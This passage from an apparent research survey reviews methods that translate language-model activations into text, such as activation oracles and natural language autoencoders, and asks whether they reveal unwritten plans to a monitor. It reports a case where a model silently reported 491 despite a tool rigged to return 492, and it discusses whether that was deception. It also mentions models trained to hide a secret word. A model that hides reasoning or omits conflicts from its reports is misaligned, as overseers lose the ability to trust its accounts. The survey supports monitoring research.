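Testing a model without its written reasoning can show that it does more work in its activations, but not what that work is. If a plan is missing from the text, someone reading the activations would have to recover the plan's content, find out when it forms and establish whether it drives the output. Probes help only with properties that researchers thought to look for. Several newer methods instead turn hidden states into free text, and they can often identify the subject of text the model hasn't written yet. The details in their descriptions are much less reliable, and researchers need to intervene on the hidden states to show whether the model acts on what is described.

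### Letting a model describe its own state

The simplest method, described in *Patchscopes* (2024), needs no training. It generalises the transplants in Future Lens by taking a hidden state from any position and layer of a source prompt and inserting it into a target prompt, which determines what the experimenter learns. For example, to find out which city the state above "in" points to, one could insert it into a prompt such as "The name of the city is".

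Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, count the logit lens as another special case of this method. A different model can also describe a hidden state, but the experimenter then has to train a map between the two models' hidden states.

### The subject of the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole paragraphs. They took the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the blank line between two paragraphs and transplanted them onto a blank line in an otherwise empty prompt. The model then wrote up to 128 tokens. In a second method, a linear map turned the same states into a vector that a separate network, SONAR, could decode into text.

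For comparison, the model also generated text from an empty prompt, the first few tokens of the original paragraph, or the whole original context. The table shows how closely each result matched the original paragraph.

| Source of the text | Similarity (cosine) | Related subject (%) | Shared details with supporting facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4 | – |
| First five tokens | 0.50 | – | 17 |
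| Transplanted states | 0.43 | 43 | 15 |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76 | 3 |
| Whole context | 0.82 | 99 | 79 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain about as much information as five tokens of the coming paragraph. But neighbouring paragraphs usually share a subject, so a decoder that only recovered the subject of the text so far would also do well. The linear map's results seem consistent with this, since it often recovers a related subject but hardly any specifics. A better baseline would be a new paragraph on the same subject as the previous one.

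Another of their experiments avoids this problem by having Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Across 20 pairs of topics, the similarity between text generated from the transplanted states and the second paragraph was 0.12 just before the blank line between the paragraphs, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model mostly focuses on the paragraph it is writing.

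However, a state from the middle of a paragraph about blockchain will probably lead to more text about blockchain, even if the state also contains information about the next topic. The method therefore shows when a topic becomes the next thing to write, which may be later than when the model first represents it.

Results for whole responses were weaker. A linear map applied to the states at the end of the prompt produced outlines that matched the response's subject at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, but only 24 percent shared even minimal details with the response. Pochinkov and colleagues count any decodable information about later text as planning, a definition that Hanna and Ameisen reject.

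### Training a model to answer questions about activations

An untrained model may describe transplanted states badly because it has never had to describe them before. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, therefore fine-tune a copy of the model to answer questions about its hidden states. The question comes with one placeholder token for each state. After the second layer, the software adds the state v to the placeholder's own state h, scaled to the same length:

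h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, which include questions about instructions the model had been given, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the states. One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. But it isn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives a wrong answer instead of none.

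Predicting the next tokens of human-written text mostly requires knowing the preceding text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) therefore switched to text that the model had written itself. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the model's chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. With these and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

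In one test, an oracle has to explain why a model is about to abandon its current line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last token's hidden state and 2.10 when given the states of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it answered the same question from the full text. An oracle that reads only one position can therefore miss much of the information in the activations.

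Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, 46.6 percent of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3 percent of the time, but only 19.4 percent of cases met that threshold.

### Descriptions that have to reproduce the state

A question can itself suggest an answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by describing a hidden state without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first turns a hidden state h into a short text, and the second uses only that text to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The usual measure is the fraction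 of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many states and h̄ is the average state. The score is 0 for always guessing h̄ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

They tried the method on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit several times, but it also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt. To test the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed a hidden state from both the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between the two states. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

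The description alone is weak evidence, since anyone who reads "carrot" and "grab it" might guess "rabbit". The steering is better evidence that the line break matters, but it may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and offer another experiment, in which the edited word isn't the model's answer. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference between the two versions made odd answers more common.

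In another case, they gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A feature circuit supported this, with features for numbers ending in 91 already active while the model read the problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. This inference is less certain, because a short description can omit things.

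In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately with just a number. They then checked whether the description of the last hidden state before the answer mentioned a plausible technique for solving the problem. Such mentions became more common early in training but declined later, even as reconstruction kept improving. A plausible technique also isn't necessarily the one the model used.

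No published study appears to have applied oracles or autoencoders to the latent steps of Coconut or latent lookahead. Researchers have so far decoded these steps with the model's own readout. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly valuable for models with latent steps.

### When a description is only a guess

A description can contain false claims and still allow good reconstruction of the hidden state. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about the input text were right 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. Nobody can calculate such a rate for claims about plans, because there is no text to check them against.

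The post also describes an experiment on the first stage of training, in which the autoencoder learns from another model's guesses about what a hidden state contains. When those guesses were deliberately false, 99.3 percent of the finished autoencoder's claims were implausible. It still explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a normal one, possibly because even the false guesses usually quoted the last token correctly, and that token accounts for much of the reconstruction.

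Even a true description may come from the describing model's own knowledge rather than the hidden states. Li and colleagues tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained to answer from hidden states was right 64 percent of the time on average, compared with 38 percent for Patchscopes. The same model also scored 64 percent when given the input text instead of hidden states.

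They then trained a model on facts about invented people and asked a describing model that didn't know these facts to read them from the first model's states. Both methods scored zero. When only the describing model knew the facts, it often reported them anyway. These answers can't have come from the states, though some could have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did somewhat better in a similar test, with about 14 percent right in open models compared with 5 percent for untrained ones.

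A guesser that sees only the text is therefore an essential control. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language, a book's historical period and a blogger's age more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text alone. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so the information was in the text, but Qwen3-8B couldn't report it when asked.

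For plans, the guesser should read everything written so far and predict the same later text. If it does as well as the description, the description adds nothing for a monitor who has the text. The description could still be accurate and could show where the model represents the information.

Another control in Bauer and colleagues' benchmark checks whether the oracle's answers differ for states taken from identical tokens in different contexts. A version for plans could compare the oracle's answers at two line breaks that follow different rhymes.

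### Whether the model acts on what the description mentions

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such readings help predict behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation and judged whether a given change to the prompt would alter what the model did. In one case, renaming the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced how often Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range from 26 of 30 attempts to 1 of 30. The agent predicted no better with access to oracles, autoencoders or sparse autoencoder features than it did by reading the conversation alone.

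The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. The test didn't allow interventions, which could have measured the effect directly. It also concerned causes in the prompt rather than plans for later text, so the descriptions may still be useful for finding plans.

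*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't necessarily mean reconstructing behaviour more accurately. Researchers therefore need to check what the model does after an intervention, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the couplet. To test for backward planning, researchers would also have to check whether the words before the rhyme change to suit it.

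Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens identifies concepts a model is ready to express by measuring how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Because it measures effects on later output, it suits the search for information about future text better than the logit lens does. But an average effect may not hold for a particular prompt, so individual readings still need testing.

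### Cost and coverage

Feature circuits explain causes in more detail than descriptions do, but they require a transcoder for every feed-forward network in the model. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuit studies of open models above 8 billion parameters are still rare, partly because few large models have public transcoders. With existing transcoders, their experiments took about one day on one large graphics processor and used 3 terabytes of disk space.

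The table compares what each method requires. The last column applies when developers pretrain a new model with a different objective, such as multi-token prediction.

| Method | What researchers must train | Reported cost | For a newly pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | negligible | works if the output layer remains |
| Patchscopes, same model | nothing | one generation per reading | works |
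| Linear map to paragraphs | one map | up to a million sample texts | refit |
| Activation oracle | a copy of the model | 10 GPU hours (8B), 90 (70B) | retrain |
| Natural language autoencoder | two copies of the model | 576 GPU hours (27B), reinforcement learning only | retrain |
| Feature circuits | a transcoder per layer | one GPU day to run, plus training | retrain |

Autoencoders also take a lot of compute to use, because they write about 500 tokens for each hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, and many chains of thought are longer than that. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging the states of neighbouring tokens. This helped to detect invented facts that spanned several tokens, but made it harder to find a secret word that was most readable at one position. Averaging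 would probably also obscure a plan stored mainly at a line break.

### After a change of training objective

If developers only fine-tune an existing model, they may not have to retrain the tools that translate its hidden states into words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model, with little loss of explained variance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also used their oracles on fine-tuned models without retraining the oracles. Apple's gated adapters don't change the states of ordinary tokens, so existing tools would work on those tokens as before. SEED and consistency training change the weights more freely, but developers could measure how much variance an old autoencoder still explains before deciding whether to train a new one.

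A model pretrained from scratch needs new readers, because its hidden states may represent the same information in different directions. A reader built from a different model can do much worse than one built from the same model. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama's states, it answered 0 to 20 percent of questions correctly, compared with 41 to 84 percent when Llama read its own.

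Latent steps also make the autoencoder harder to train, because the first stage of training relies on summaries of the text up to a given token and a latent step adds no text to summarise. In latent lookahead, researchers could use the real tokens that each step stands for, but in Coconut they would have only the question and whatever the model writes afterwards.

Patchscopes and the logit lens need no refitting, but changing the training objective can still alter how well they work. Multi-token training might store later words in a form that the model can use but not describe, so the readings would get worse even if the states contained more information about those words. Separately trained oracles could also differ in accuracy, which would make two models look more different than they are. For a fair comparison, researchers would train both oracles the same way and subtract, for each model,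 the score of a predictor that sees only the text. Patching needs no trained reader, so they could use it on both models to check whether the information the oracles report affects the models' outputs.
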